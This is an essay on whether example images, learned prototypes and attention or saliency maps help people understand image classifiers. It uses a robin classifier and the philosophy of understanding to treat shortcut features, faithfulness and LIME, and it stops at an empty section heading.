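# Whether people can understand machine-learning models through examples, prototypes and attention maps

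## What do examples, prototypes and attention maps show a user?

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, a branch of computer science, try to make machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its decision rule from data, using a method its makers specify. Such models help to diagnose skin cancer and steer cars, but as Beisbart and Räz observe in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), even computer scientists often cannot tell why the models predict so well or what exactly they have learned. Some of the interest in explaining them is legal, because the European Union's data protection regulation of 2016 includes a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions.

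Many methods explain a model by giving the user something to look at. Some show examples, which are real or artificial inputs used to explain the model. Others show a pair of matching image patches, one of which stands for a "prototype" that the model has learned, or a coloured map of the parts of the input that the model drew on most. People take in these displays quickly, which makes them appealing but also calls for caution, because a person can find a picture convincing without learning anything true about the model.

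### From a photograph to a label

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Suppose a nature reserve uses one to label photographs of birds, and one of its labels is "robin", the class Mann (2024) uses as an illustration in *Understanding via exemplification in XAI*. The developers trained the classifier by running it on photographs whose labels they knew and adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network influences the next, until its outputs mostly matched those labels. A robin has a reddish breast and face, and most of the training photographs of robins also show green leaves behind the bird.

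A new photograph reaches the model as numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 of them, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. What happens next depends on the design. In the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), the program cuts the image into squares of, say, 16 by 16 pixels (196 of them here) and turns each square into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix information between the squares. Convolutional networks, an older design, work up from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Either way the last layers hold some hundreds or thousands of numbers that summarise the picture, which engineers call features. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these features, which Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious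 Features Everywhere*, write as

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{D} w_{kj}\,\phi(x)_j + b_k$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\phi(x)_j$ the value of feature $j$, $w_{kj}$ the weight of that feature for class $k$, and $b_k$ a constant for the class. A last step turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 4 for robin, 2 for sparrow and 1 for wren become about 84, 11 and 4 per cent, and the program prints "robin".

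Anyone who has the model file can print out every weight. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that the weights and the photograph's pixel values already explain the output in a strict sense, because the label can be deduced from them. But this doesn't help anyone understand the output. The Vision Transformers that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained have between 86 and 632 million parameters, and the file doesn't describe features in terms such as "red breast". The weight on feature 1,204 is informative only to someone who knows what makes that feature large, which depends on all the layers before it. Beisbart and Räz locate the difficulty here, because scientists who know every parameter still cannot easily match the activity of the neurons with anything a person would recognise in the data. They also find the strict sense of "explain" rather stipulative,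 since researchers who work hard for explainability evidently do not think they already have it.

### Red breast or green leaves

The reserve's classifier could have done about equally well in training by responding to the robin's breast or to the leaves. The leaves would be a shortcut feature, which means they accompany the right answer in the data but don't make it right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. A classifier that relied on the leaves would score well until it was tested on photos of a robin on snow or a hedge with no bird in it.

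Image models can mistake something that often appears with an object for the object itself. Neuhaus and colleagues searched for such features, which they call spurious, in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. A bird feeder is visible in 15 per cent of its training images for "hummingbird", and part of one in another 15 per cent. When the researchers collected pictures of feeders without hummingbirds, four different models labelled them "hummingbird", even where bees were sitting on the feeder and "bee" was one of the available classes. In all, the researchers found 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

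A real robin classifier most likely uses both the bird and the leaves, and relies more on the bird. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 vision models on photographs in which they had separated the object from the background. When they put the object on plain black, plain white or visual noise, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. When they removed the object and filled in the scene behind it, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing among 1,000 classes.

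The effect of the background varies with the test, though. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, on Waterbirds. This dataset consists of composite pictures of water birds and land birds on fitting and unfitting backgrounds. CLIP got 74.5 per cent right overall but only 51.3 per cent for the worst combination of bird and background, which is about as good as guessing between the two labels. CLIP is also less accurate on real photographs of animals in unusual places, such as polar bears on grass, according to the description of the CounterAnimal dataset in *SwordBench* (2026).

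The house finch, whose males have red on the head and breast, is a real case similar to the robin example. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) asked crowd workers to look at visualisations of single features in a network, and they marked one of the finch's features as core and another as spurious. Mild noise lowered the network's accuracy by 3 points when applied to the core feature and by 25 when applied to the spurious one. Stronger noise lowered it by 60 points in both cases, so even a direct test of what the network relies on can give different results depending on the noise level.

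### What appears on the screen

Suppose that the reserve's classifier has labelled a new photograph "robin" and that a visitor asks why.

A program can search the training data for the images nearest to a new one and show the user, say, five of them, all robins on branches. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, point out that "nearest" can refer to the raw pixels, in which case the result reflects the data more than the model, or to the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, in which case it also reflects the model. The user can't tell from either version which similarity mattered, such as the robins' red breasts or the leaves behind them. If two objects are both red and round, a user may think the model responded to the colour when it responded to the shape. Another display shows data prototypes, which are real images that some procedure has selected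 as typical of a class, such as robins.

A network with learned prototypes gives a more specific explanation. It draws a box around part of the new photograph, such as a bird's breast, and shows a patch from a training photograph beside it, with a score for how alike the two are. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes one such network, ProtoPNet. In the paper's illustration, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for similarity to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for similarity to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The network combines many such scores to choose a species. The prototype itself is a vector inside the network, and the patch on the screen is the piece of a training image that represents it.

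An attention map overlays the photograph with transparent colour, brightest where the attention weights are largest. An attention weight is the share, between 0 and 1, that a model gives one part of its input when it combines information from all parts. For the new photograph, the map might be bright over the breast and dark over the leaves. Chen and colleagues object that this kind of map shows which parts matter without showing any earlier case that those parts resemble.

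A saliency map looks much the same but is calculated differently. It shows how much each part of the input influenced the output. Some programs compute it from gradients, which measure how much the class score would shift if a pixel changed slightly. Others cover or alter parts of the image and record how the score changes. Mann complains that saliency maps pick out regions, not features, and the same is true of attention maps. If the bird's breast is highlighted, the model could be responding to the red, the curve of the body or the texture of the feathers. A pixel map also cannot show a property of the whole picture, such as its contrast.

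### One decision, one class or the whole model

The visitor asked about one photograph. She wants what philosophers call understanding-why, which is understanding why one particular thing is so. The reserve's managers may care more about what the model classifies as a robin in general, including in photographs nobody has taken yet. An engineer who has to repair the classifier may want to know how the whole model works, from pixels to labels and across all the classes. That is close to objectual understanding, the understanding of a whole subject or system. Theorists distinguish it from understanding-why, but they still dispute the grounds for the distinction.

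Saliency and attention maps explain a single decision. Mann notes that a user cannot safely assume that the region highlighted in one image will matter in other images with the same feature, and that it is often hard to tell how widely such an explanation applies. Similar photographs also explain a single decision, because the search for them starts from one input. Data prototypes describe a whole class, but Poché and colleagues mention that most procedures select them without using the model, so the user gets an overview of the photographs and perhaps learns nothing about the classifier. Learned prototypes work at both levels. The matched patches explain one label, and the ten prototypes that Chen and colleagues assign to each species give a fair picture of what the network classifies as that species.

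These displays show little about the model as a whole. Even in ProtoPNet, an ordinary convolutional network turns the pixels into the vectors that are compared with the prototypes, and that network is as hard to understand as any other. A user could study hundreds of maps and work out a general account of the model, but that account would be her own inference and could be wrong.

### Convincing explanations and true ones

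Similar photographs and saliency maps are usually post hoc explanations, computed for a finished model. Other explanations are built into how the model decides. Chen and colleagues claim this advantage for ProtoPNet, which calculates its answer from the same similarity scores it shows the user. Attention maps don't fit neatly into either category, because the weights are part of the computation but a researcher draws the map afterwards and has to choose which weights to include. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers still have to check any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". They cite attention as a mechanism that researchers first accepted as inherently interpretable and later came to doubt.

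The check is meant to test faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Suppose the robin classifier relies almost entirely on leaves. A map that highlights the bird's breast would be plausible but unfaithful, and a visitor would accept it. If the map highlighted the leaves instead, it would be faithful, but she might well conclude that the mapping software was broken.

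People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would already have to know how the model works. Even if an explanation helps people do better at their task, it may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented program that highlights random meaningful words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had no connection with how the model reached its answer.

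Tests of faithfulness change the model or its input. One test erases the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. Another replaces the model's weights with random numbers. If a method still produces the same pictures, it explains nothing about the model, a point for which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites Adebayo and colleagues. These measures are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem because the measures rest on different assumptions and their results can differ between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for the user's purpose, rather than simply whether it is faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so will be wrong about some inputs.

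### The classifier and the birds

Understanding a classifier is different from understanding robins, though the two are easily confused. Mann separates them by treating "robin" as the class of images that the classifier labels "robin", rightly or wrongly. Someone who fully understood a classifier that relies on leaves would know a good deal about where people photograph robins but almost nothing about the birds themselves. An ornithologist, who knows the birds well, may assume that the red breast in the five similar photographs is the obvious reason for the label, when the model responded to the background or to a watermark she never noticed.

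Some philosophers hold that people can learn about a subject from a model they understand poorly. Beisbart and Räz discuss Emily Sullivan's argument for this view, which uses the example of a network for identifying melanoma. In her view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of knowledge about how the model relates to the thing in the world. If that uncertainty is low, scientists can learn about melanoma from the network even if they cannot follow its inner workings. For the robin classifier, link uncertainty would be high until someone found out about the leaves.

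Suppose three people work at the reserve, and in every photograph they have seen so far, the robins sit among leaves and the other birds do not. A ranger trusts the classifier because she compared 500 of its labels with an ornithologist's and found 480 of them right. Her trust is well founded for photographs like those, but she doesn't know what the classifier responds to. A volunteer has watched the labels all summer and can predict which photographs will get "robin". He would predict just as well whether the classifier used the breast or the leaves, because he has never seen one without the other. The warden understands what the classifier counts as a robin. She knows that it relies mostly on the leaves, so she can predict and explain that a robin on snow will probably get some other label and that an empty hedge may get "robin". The question is whether similar photographs, a matched prototype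 or an attention map can give the ranger or the volunteer the warden's understanding, or only make them surer of what they already believed.

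## What does understanding require beyond justified belief and correct prediction?

Suppose the reserve's classifier labels a robin on a snowy fence "sparrow". When the receptionist asks why, the engineer tells him that the model has learned a spurious correlation with the background. She is right, and he has good reason to believe her, because she knows the software and has never misled him. He now has a justified true belief about why the model failed, and he can repeat her explanation to visitors word for word. But he has only a dim idea of what a spurious correlation is. He couldn't tell a visitor whether the model would correctly label a robin on a brick wall, and it doesn't occur to him that the model might label an empty hedge "robin".

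The volunteer has the opposite trouble. All summer he has kept a table of the photographs and their labels, and when a new photograph comes in he finds the rows most like it and reads off the answer. He is nearly always right, but he can't say what would change a label. To see why, let $r$ be 1 if a photograph shows a red breast and 0 if not, let $g$ be 1 if it shows green leaves and 0 if not, and suppose the classifier prints "robin" whenever

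$$a\,r + b\,g > 1$$

In every photograph in the table, $r$ and $g$ are equal. A classifier with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, which uses only the breast, would have produced this table, and so would one with $a = 0$ and $b = 2$, which uses only the leaves. The two classify the robin on the fence differently, because there $r$ is 1 and $g$ is 0. Another summer of similar photographs wouldn't help the volunteer tell the two classifiers apart.

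### What-if questions

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes someone much like the receptionist. This person has often heard from serious news outlets that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how they do it. Páez grants that this person knows why the earth is warming but says they don't understand why, because they couldn't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if there were another eruption the size of Krakatoa's in 1883. The philosopher James Woodward calls questions like these what-if-things-had-been-different questions.

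Woodward's account of causes also tells people how to find the answers. As Fleisher (2022) explains it in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else that might affect the second, produces a particular change in the second across a variety of circumstances. The volunteer has seen thousands of photographs but has made no such change. The engineer could test whether the leaves cause the label by replacing them with snow, keeping the bird as it was and running the classifier again. If the label changed in most of a few hundred photographs, the leaves would be a cause.

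Philosophers often say that someone like the receptionist knows a reason but doesn't grasp it. Grasping is a metaphor, as Fleisher admits, and most attempts to make it precise describe what a person who grasps an explanation can do. Alison Hills describes it as a kind of cognitive control over the link between a fact and the reason for it. Someone with this control can follow another person's explanation, give it in her own words, draw the right conclusion about a similar case and explain that case too. The receptionist only half follows the engineer's sentence and can't do the rest. The warden can do all of it easily, because she can use what she knows about the leaves to work out that a robin on a brick wall is also at risk and to tell a visitor why.

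### One label and the whole classifier

Jonathan Kvanvig distinguishes understanding-why from objectual understanding, which is the understanding of a whole system. He thinks a person can know many unrelated facts and still lack objectual understanding until she has pieced them together. According to Stephen Grimm, the object of this kind of understanding is a system whose parts depend on one another. Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* borrows Grimm's example of the New York subway, which someone understands by seeing how its elements relate to each other.

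Grimm doesn't think understanding why something happens is different in nature from understanding a whole subject. To say what a volcano would do to the climate, a person needs some idea of the structure and chemistry of the atmosphere, so understanding why the earth is warming is a small piece of understanding the climate. Páez accepts the argument and concludes that nobody can understand a model's decision without some understanding of the model.

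If that is right, a picture that explains one label will help only a viewer who already knows something about the classifier, though perhaps not much. Suppose the receptionist had known that the classifier learned from photographs in which robins mostly sat among leaves, and that nothing in the training marked which part of a photograph was the bird. If he had also been told what "spurious" means, he could have worked out both the brick wall case and the hedge case from the engineer's one sentence. He would still understand far less than the engineer, but understanding comes in degrees. In Fleisher's example, a climate scientist understands why wildfires have become more frequent better than a layperson does, but can give the layperson real understanding by talking about temperature and drought.

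### Is understanding just knowledge?

In Kareem Khalifa's view, understanding is just knowledge, and to understand why something is so is to know an explanation of it. He can accept that people who understand can do the things Hills lists. According to Fleisher, Khalifa suggests that people have these abilities because they know the causes.

Hills and Khalifa would agree that the volunteer doesn't understand, because he knows no explanation and can't deal with a changed photograph. They seem to disagree about the receptionist, who knows a correct explanation but can do nothing with it. Henk de Regt uses a similar case to show that knowing a cause isn't enough for understanding. A student who says that the earth is warming "because of the increase of CO2" is right, but de Regt thinks she doesn't understand the warming until she has a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

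Someone who shares Khalifa's view can fairly reply that both the receptionist and the student lack knowledge. The receptionist knows that the engineer's sentence is true, but he hardly knows what it means. If someone explained the term and told him that the background in question is green leaves, he would probably manage the brick wall without practising any further skill. The student does not know the steps from carbon dioxide to heat. The reply is less convincing if people can know the relevant facts and still fail to use them, which does seem to happen. Páez cites an experiment in which van der Waa and colleagues gave participants rule-based explanations of a system's advice. The participants got better at naming the factor that had decided a piece of advice, but no better at predicting the advice in new situations. Khalifa could say that they still knew too little, and it is hard to think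 of an experiment that would settle the matter, because he can redescribe almost any missing ability as missing knowledge.

Peter Lipton thought that people could gain understanding from a device without being able to put an explanation into words. For example, an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can show someone why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky. This raises a difficulty for both sides, because someone who can't put the explanation into words fails part of Hills's test, and if she knows an explanation in Khalifa's sense, she knows it only tacitly. Viewers may likewise learn something from pictures of what a classifier is doing that a written quiz would not detect.

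On either view, a good test of such pictures includes changed cases, so the dispute matters less for testing than it might seem. The receptionist would pass a test that only required him to repeat the reason. If all the photographs were like those in his table, the volunteer would pass a test of simulatability, which measures how well people predict a model's outputs.

### Does an explanation have to be true?

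According to Páez, virtually all epistemologists think that a person who understands why something happened must have a true explanation of it. He quotes an example from Duncan Pritchard in which a man believes that vandals burned down his house, when the cause was faulty wiring. The man may have a detailed and coherent story about the vandals, but he doesn't understand why his house burned down.

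Páez replies with the example of an engineer who uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to say that this prevents the engineer from understanding the collapse. Catherine Elgin thinks science cannot do without such falsehoods. She calls a model "true enough" if it is approximately true, or if it is wrong only in irrelevant respects or in cases nobody cares about. Páez gives the example of a subway map, which shows the wrong distances between stations to make the network easy to read but must show the right number of lines, stations and intersections. Some philosophers take a position in between. Kvanvig, for example, allows false details as long as the central claims are true.

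These examples conflict less than they appear to, because both sides could accept that an explanation must be right about whatever made the difference and may be wrong about the rest. The homeowner is wrong about what started the fire, which is what he wants to know. Newton's theory is wrong about objects moving at close to the speed of light, but no part of the bridge was moving that fast. Suppose that removing the leaves changes the classifier's label in 95 photographs out of 100, and removing the red breast changes it in 5. "It goes by the leaves" is then not quite true, but it is true enough for the warden, though not for a researcher who wants to study those 5 photographs. Someone who believes "it goes by the red breast" is, like the homeowner, wrong about the thing they want to know.

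Páez goes further and claims that nobody can give a true causal explanation of an opaque model's decisions, so anyone who wants to understand them must give up the truth requirement. *Axe the X in XAI* defends this claim against Erasmus and colleagues, who hold that the weights and pixels already explain the label. Páez objects that people can't make sense of the path from the input through the hidden layers, and that no one can check which parameters the network is using because very many settings would predict equally well.

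The argument about checking parameters seems mistaken when the model's file is available. The same training data could have produced many different parameter settings, but the file contains only one of them, and the engineer can read it. Páez is right that people can't make sense of the path through the network, but that only shows that a true explanation would be useless to them. As with the subway map, the reason to simplify is therefore that people need something they can follow, and that need doesn't excuse an explanation that is wrong about what the classifier relies on.

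### Simplified models of a model

Some critics think that post hoc explanations are wrong in just this way. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call them "fool's gold" and say that they produce only "ersatz understanding", because the reasons they give need not be the model's actual reasons. Fleisher calls this the rationalisation objection. His main example is LIME, a method from 2016 that builds a simple stand-in for a classifier in the neighbourhood of one input. To explain why a photograph got the label "robin", the program makes many copies of it with different regions covered in grey and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. For an image, the equation can take the form

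$$h(z) = c + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey, $w_i$ is the amount that region adds to the score for "robin", and $c$ is a constant. If the leaves get a weight of 0.6 and every other region gets less than 0.1, the program shows the user the leaves and greys out the rest. The method can expose serious faults. In one case a classifier was good at telling wolves from huskies, and LIME showed that it was relying on the snow in the pictures.

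The equation works nothing like the network, and it sometimes predicts a different label. According to the objection, a stand-in with both differences probably gives people no significant understanding of the original. Fleisher admits both differences but rejects the conclusion, because respected scientific models differ from the world in the same ways. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure $P$ and volume $V$ of a gas to its amount $n$ and temperature $T$, with $R$ a constant. The theory behind it treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and never attracted one another. No such molecules exist, and the van der Waals equation, which adds terms for the interactions between real molecules, is more accurate. But students who learn the simpler law still understand something about gases.

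Other models contain much larger falsehoods. Vampire bats share blood with neighbours that have failed to feed, and biologists use a model to explain how this habit could evolve. The model assumes that bats reproduce asexually and that their population is infinite. These assumptions remove the chance effects of inheritance and finite population size, which makes it easier to see that returning favours benefits bats in the long run. Philosophers call such deliberate misrepresentations idealisations.

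Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. Its equation is short enough for a person to work out on paper. The greyed-out regions show which parts of the photograph made no important difference. LIME uses only inputs similar to the original, so it picks out changes that people could plausibly make, such as a small rise in income for someone denied a loan. In his account, a person understands why a model made a decision if she accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns, and can use that information. He considers this sufficient for understanding but allows that there may be other ways to understand.

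His reply shows only that post hoc explanations can give understanding in principle. He concedes that anyone can make a very simple model that is obviously false, so simplicity counts in a model's favour only if the model also predicts well. A user should rely on LIME's equation only if it matches the classifier's output on the great majority of the altered copies. He also reports that LIME and SHAP, another method that ranks features by importance, may rank different features as most important for the same decision. He leaves open how many current uses of post hoc explanations succeed.

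Agreement on labels isn't enough either. A stand-in that used only the red breast would agree with a leaf-based classifier on every photograph in the volunteer's table, but it would misidentify the feature the classifier uses, which is what the warden needs to know. LIME offers some protection against this error because it can cover the breast and the leaves separately, while a stand-in fitted only to ordinary photographs offers none.

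The comparison with physics also has a weak point. The gas law's false assumption doesn't mislead a physicist, because she knows that real molecules attract one another and roughly when the law breaks down. A visitor who sees bright leaves in a grey picture doesn't have this background, so she needs someone to tell her how far the explanation applies.

### Accounts made for AI

Páez recommends explaining an opaque model with a simpler one, such as a short decision tree or a list of if-then rules. The simpler model has to fit the original well, come with a clear statement of its limits and be easy enough for its intended users. One of his examples is a list of rules for predicting the risk of stroke, which is about as complex as the scoring systems that doctors already use. He calls his account pragmatic because whether an explanation is good enough depends on who the users are and what they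 need. A doctor or parole officer isn't expected to become a computer scientist to work with a model. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he adds that people show their understanding by using information successfully, for instance by fixing a system, profiting from it or gaming it.

Páez doesn't think functional understanding is enough. He takes the term from psychologists, who contrast knowing what something is for with knowing how its parts produce what it does. An alarm clock beeps both because its owner wants to wake up at seven and because a circuit has closed. For a classifier, Páez takes functional understanding to cover its purpose and how its outputs vary with its inputs, but not what happens in between. He compares a user who settles for this to someone who trusts an oracle. She can't tell whether patterns in past data will hold in future data, and the volunteer misled by the snow had the same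 problem. Designers may also give her oversimplified explanations that suit her expectations. And if a decision does harm, past accuracy alone won't show who is to blame. Páez accepts that none of this matters much for book and film recommendations.

His own proposal is open to some of the same criticism. Fitting a decision tree to a network's inputs and outputs doesn't involve examining the network itself, and in *Axe the X in XAI* he describes the relation between tree and network as functional. He also gives conflicting accounts of tinkering. In the 2019 paper he recommends adjusting one part of a system and watching the others as a way to begin to understand it. Later in the same paper he says that people who vary a model's inputs aren't reasoning about genuine counterfactuals and can form only weakly supported generalisations. But scientists learn a great deal about causes from experiments,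 and a careful user could probably do the same, provided the changes separate the possible causes. For example, the volunteer would learn more from ten photographs of robins without leaves and leaves without robins than from keeping his table for another year.

Some researchers in explainable AI leave the nature of understanding to philosophers and ask directly what a person can do with a system. They sort the relevant abilities into six groups:

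- recognising what an output means, such as reading "robin, 84 per cent" as a label and a probability;
- assessing whether an output is acceptable;
- predicting the output for a new input;
- intervening on the input or the system to get a desired result;
- explaining what caused an output or how the system works;
- designing a system by specifying its parts and how they work together.

The later abilities tend to be harder, but a person can have one without those before it. The engineer might be able to explain exactly how the classifier reached "house finch" but be unable to assess the label because she knows little about birds. Not every user needs all six abilities. The visitor may only want to assess one label, while someone repairing the classifier has to intervene.

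One objection is that people can appear to have an ability without understanding anything. The receptionist sounds as if he is explaining, and the volunteer does predict. Researchers can meet much of this objection with stricter tests, such as asking the receptionist to rephrase his explanation and the volunteer to predict labels for altered photographs. People can also understand a system but be unable to show it, perhaps because they lack the right words. This matters less for practical purposes, such as when the reserve needs someone who can actually catch wrong labels.

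*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into comprehension, which is knowing that something is so, and "enabledness", which is knowing how to do or decide something. Each can range from shallow to deep. The receptionist has shallow comprehension and almost no enabledness. The volunteer can do more, but his enabledness is also shallow, because he depends on one aid and always uses it in the same way. A person can also have a deep understanding of one kind and little of the other. Someone may know all about spinning wheels and fibres without being able to spin a stable thread, and native speakers of English use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly without being able to say why. Buschmeier and colleagues think that such extremes are rare, since each form of understanding usually helps the other develop. When both are deep,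 a person has what they call agency and can control a situation flexibly to reach her own goals.

They apply this to a bank customer whose loan application a system has rejected. She asks what would have happened with a higher income or a smaller loan, tries different figures and learns which loans she could get. They think this deepens her understanding and enables her to make informed decisions. Páez objects that many methods of this kind change one input and hold all the others fixed, as if the inputs were independent, so users learn how to change the output but not why it changes. This matters in practice because a customer who changes jobs to earn more will also have spent less time with her employer, which the bank's system may count against her. But trying different amounts is enough if she only wants to know how much she can borrow this week.

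Buschmeier and colleagues treat any difference between knowledge and understanding as marginal, which puts them closer to Khalifa than to Páez. But they distinguish how well people think they understand from how well they do. They expect people to misjudge their comprehension more often than their ability to act, presumably because a failed attempt is hard to overlook. An explanation system should therefore give little weight to a user's nod or "I see", and more to her carrying out a task or asking a question that only makes sense if she has understood.

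The accounts set different conditions for counting as someone who understands:

| Account | What the user must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Hills | Follow an explanation, restate it in her own words, and reach and explain conclusions about similar cases |
| Kvanvig and Grimm, on whole systems | See how the parts fit together and depend on one another |
| Khalifa | Know a correct explanation, from which the other abilities follow |
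| Elgin | Put to use an explanation that is true enough for the purpose |
| Fleisher | Accept an explanation with information about causal patterns and use that information (sufficient, perhaps not necessary) |
| Páez | Use a simplified model successfully, reason about changed cases and know where the simplified model fails |
| Six groups of abilities | Recognise, assess, predict, intervene, explain or design, as the purpose requires |
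| Buschmeier and colleagues | Say what is so and act on it, both flexibly enough for the user's own goals |

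## How can an example show a person what a model responds to?

The warden can say what the classifier would do with a robin on snow. A photograph of a robin among leaves shows nothing about snow, so it isn't obvious how a visitor could learn to do the same from photographs. Catherine Elgin has a theory of how people learn from examples, and Mann applies it to the pictures that researchers use to explain image classifiers. In this theory, much depends on the visitor working out which parts of a picture matter. Psychologists have started to measure how people do this, and find that they rely heavily on what they themselves would have said the picture showed.

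### The colour card

A customer who wants to paint his kitchen can use a card of colour samples to learn something about paint he hasn't opened and walls he hasn't painted. Elgin uses such cards as her standard example in *True Enough* (2017). Mann divides the theory into five parts.

A paint card can show a feature only if it has that feature, or "instantiates" it, in Elgin's term. A customer can see a shade of green in a green rectangle but not in the words "sea green", which only name it. Similarly, anyone can decide that a pencil stands for a robin, but the pencil can show the color of a robin's breast only if it is the same red.

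The card also has to refer to the paint. A leaf outside the shop may be the same green, but it doesn't refer to the paint because nobody uses it to find out what is in the tin. Reference depends on how people use a thing, so a photograph of a robin in a birch tree can be an example of "robin" in one collection and of "birch" in another. When a program explains a classifier, the label or the user's question usually determines what the picture refers to.

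Because the card refers to its colour, it stands for everything that shares the colour, such as the paint in the tin, the finished wall and a matching curtain. Elgin calls this typification, and it explains how an example can teach people about things they haven't seen. A customer who has understood the card can say whether a new curtain matches, and being able to judge new cases in this way is one mark of understanding.

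The paint card is also small, stiff and rectangular, but the customer ignores those features. No example can draw attention to all its features at once, so emphasising some means neglecting others. For Elgin, this selectivity allows an idealised model to be false and still instructive. She also applies the theory to art and science. A painting by Jackson Pollock exemplifies the viscosity of paint, and in *Making Manifest*, Elgin (2011) argues that scientific experiments use exemplification to make aspects of nature plain.

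The last part is interpretation, where most of the problems arise. The customer has to recognise that the colour matters and the shape doesn't. A visitor looking at a photograph of a robin has a harder task, because the photograph has countless features and most of them are what Elgin calls inert, meaning irrelevant to the point. Even if she correctly picks out the red breast, she has to know which group of images it marks out, which might be nearly all of those that the classifier labels "robin" or only a minority. She can't tell from the photograph, because the answer depends on how someone chose it.

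Elgin uses the term "stage setting" for anything that makes an example easier to interpret. An ornithologist can point at the bird's breast in a picture, or hold the picture next to one of a red-breasted flycatcher so that the differences stand out. A field guide can print small arrows beside the features that matter. A teacher can choose a bird whose important features are large and obvious, or draw a bird with hardly any other features. The colour card is an extreme case of this last method because it shows almost nothing but colours.

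### The photograph and the field guide

Mann asks her readers to imagine trying to learn why birdwatchers assign certain birds to a species unfamiliar to the reader. A photograph shows them an odd specimen among several other unfamiliar birds. A drawing in a field guide shows them a typical bird, with its characteristic marks emphasized and everything else subdued. The drawing teaches them more, although the photograph is more realistic. Roger Tory Peterson, whose field guides shaped the genre, explained that an artist can leave out clutter and show the marks clearly, while a photograph depends on the light, the angle and luck.

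Mann calls an example like the photograph a sample and one like the drawing an exemplar. (Elgin uses "exemplar" for anything that exemplifies.) The distinction is a matter of degree, because it depends on how much extra stage setting a viewer needs to read the picture correctly. A natural photograph can be an exemplar if it is plain enough, though an artificial picture gives its maker more control.

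Her argument concerns understanding why a classifier puts certain images in a class. To gain this, a user has to connect features of the images with the label, so a picture helps only if it exemplifies features that the classifier typically relies on. A modern network relies on too many features for any one picture to show. Three pictures can show that a robin's upper parts may be grey, olive or brown, which a single picture can't, but dozens of pictures would often still leave much out. Someone therefore has to choose the features that matter most for the purpose, and the user's understanding will be partial. Mann thinks that a picture serves this purpose best if it has five properties:

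- It points up the features that matter, for instance with a contrast or a highlighted area.
- It plays down inert features, preferably by leaving them out. This isn't always possible, because a shape without colour looks the same as a white one.
- It has a clear scope. If a skin cancer classifier learned mostly from pictures of light skin, a user needs to know that a typical "melanoma" picture may not represent what the classifier does with darker skin.
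- It shows features that are relevant in the context, which depends on who is asking and why.
- It shows features that people can recognise in new images. They needn't be everyday concepts. Researchers have found neurons that respond where fine detail gives way to coarse detail, and people can learn to see this although they don't sort objects by it.

Mann applies this standard to existing methods and finds that sets of real images do worst. Users can tell fairly easily that the images represent typical members of the class, but they get almost no help in finding the relevant features. Saliency maps do better because they narrow the search to a region, though it is unclear how widely they apply. A method called Anchors is meant to fix this by giving a rule and the range of inputs over which it holds. For photographs, however, the rule refers to a patch of the image, and users can't tell how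 closely a new image has to match that patch.

Mann prefers artificial images that a program generates from the network itself. The program adjusts the pixels to make the score for "robin" as high as possible, so the image contains mainly features that the network associates with robins. Without constraints, the program tends to produce a surreal picture with fragments of several birds. Researchers can constrain it to produce more natural images, but features such as a branch or a patch of sky may then reappear because they usually accompany birds. Mann therefore says only that these images come close to being exemplars.

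The ranking depends on the purpose she has chosen. A visitor who wants to know about one label would probably learn more from a saliency map. The comparison with field guides also overstates the merits of the generated images. Peterson knew which marks distinguish the species and drew them for readers whose difficulties he understood, but a program that maximises a score makes its images without regard to readers. Experiments can test whether people learn more from these images, and in at least one, people predicted a neuron's responses better from natural images.

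### Are good exemplars possible?

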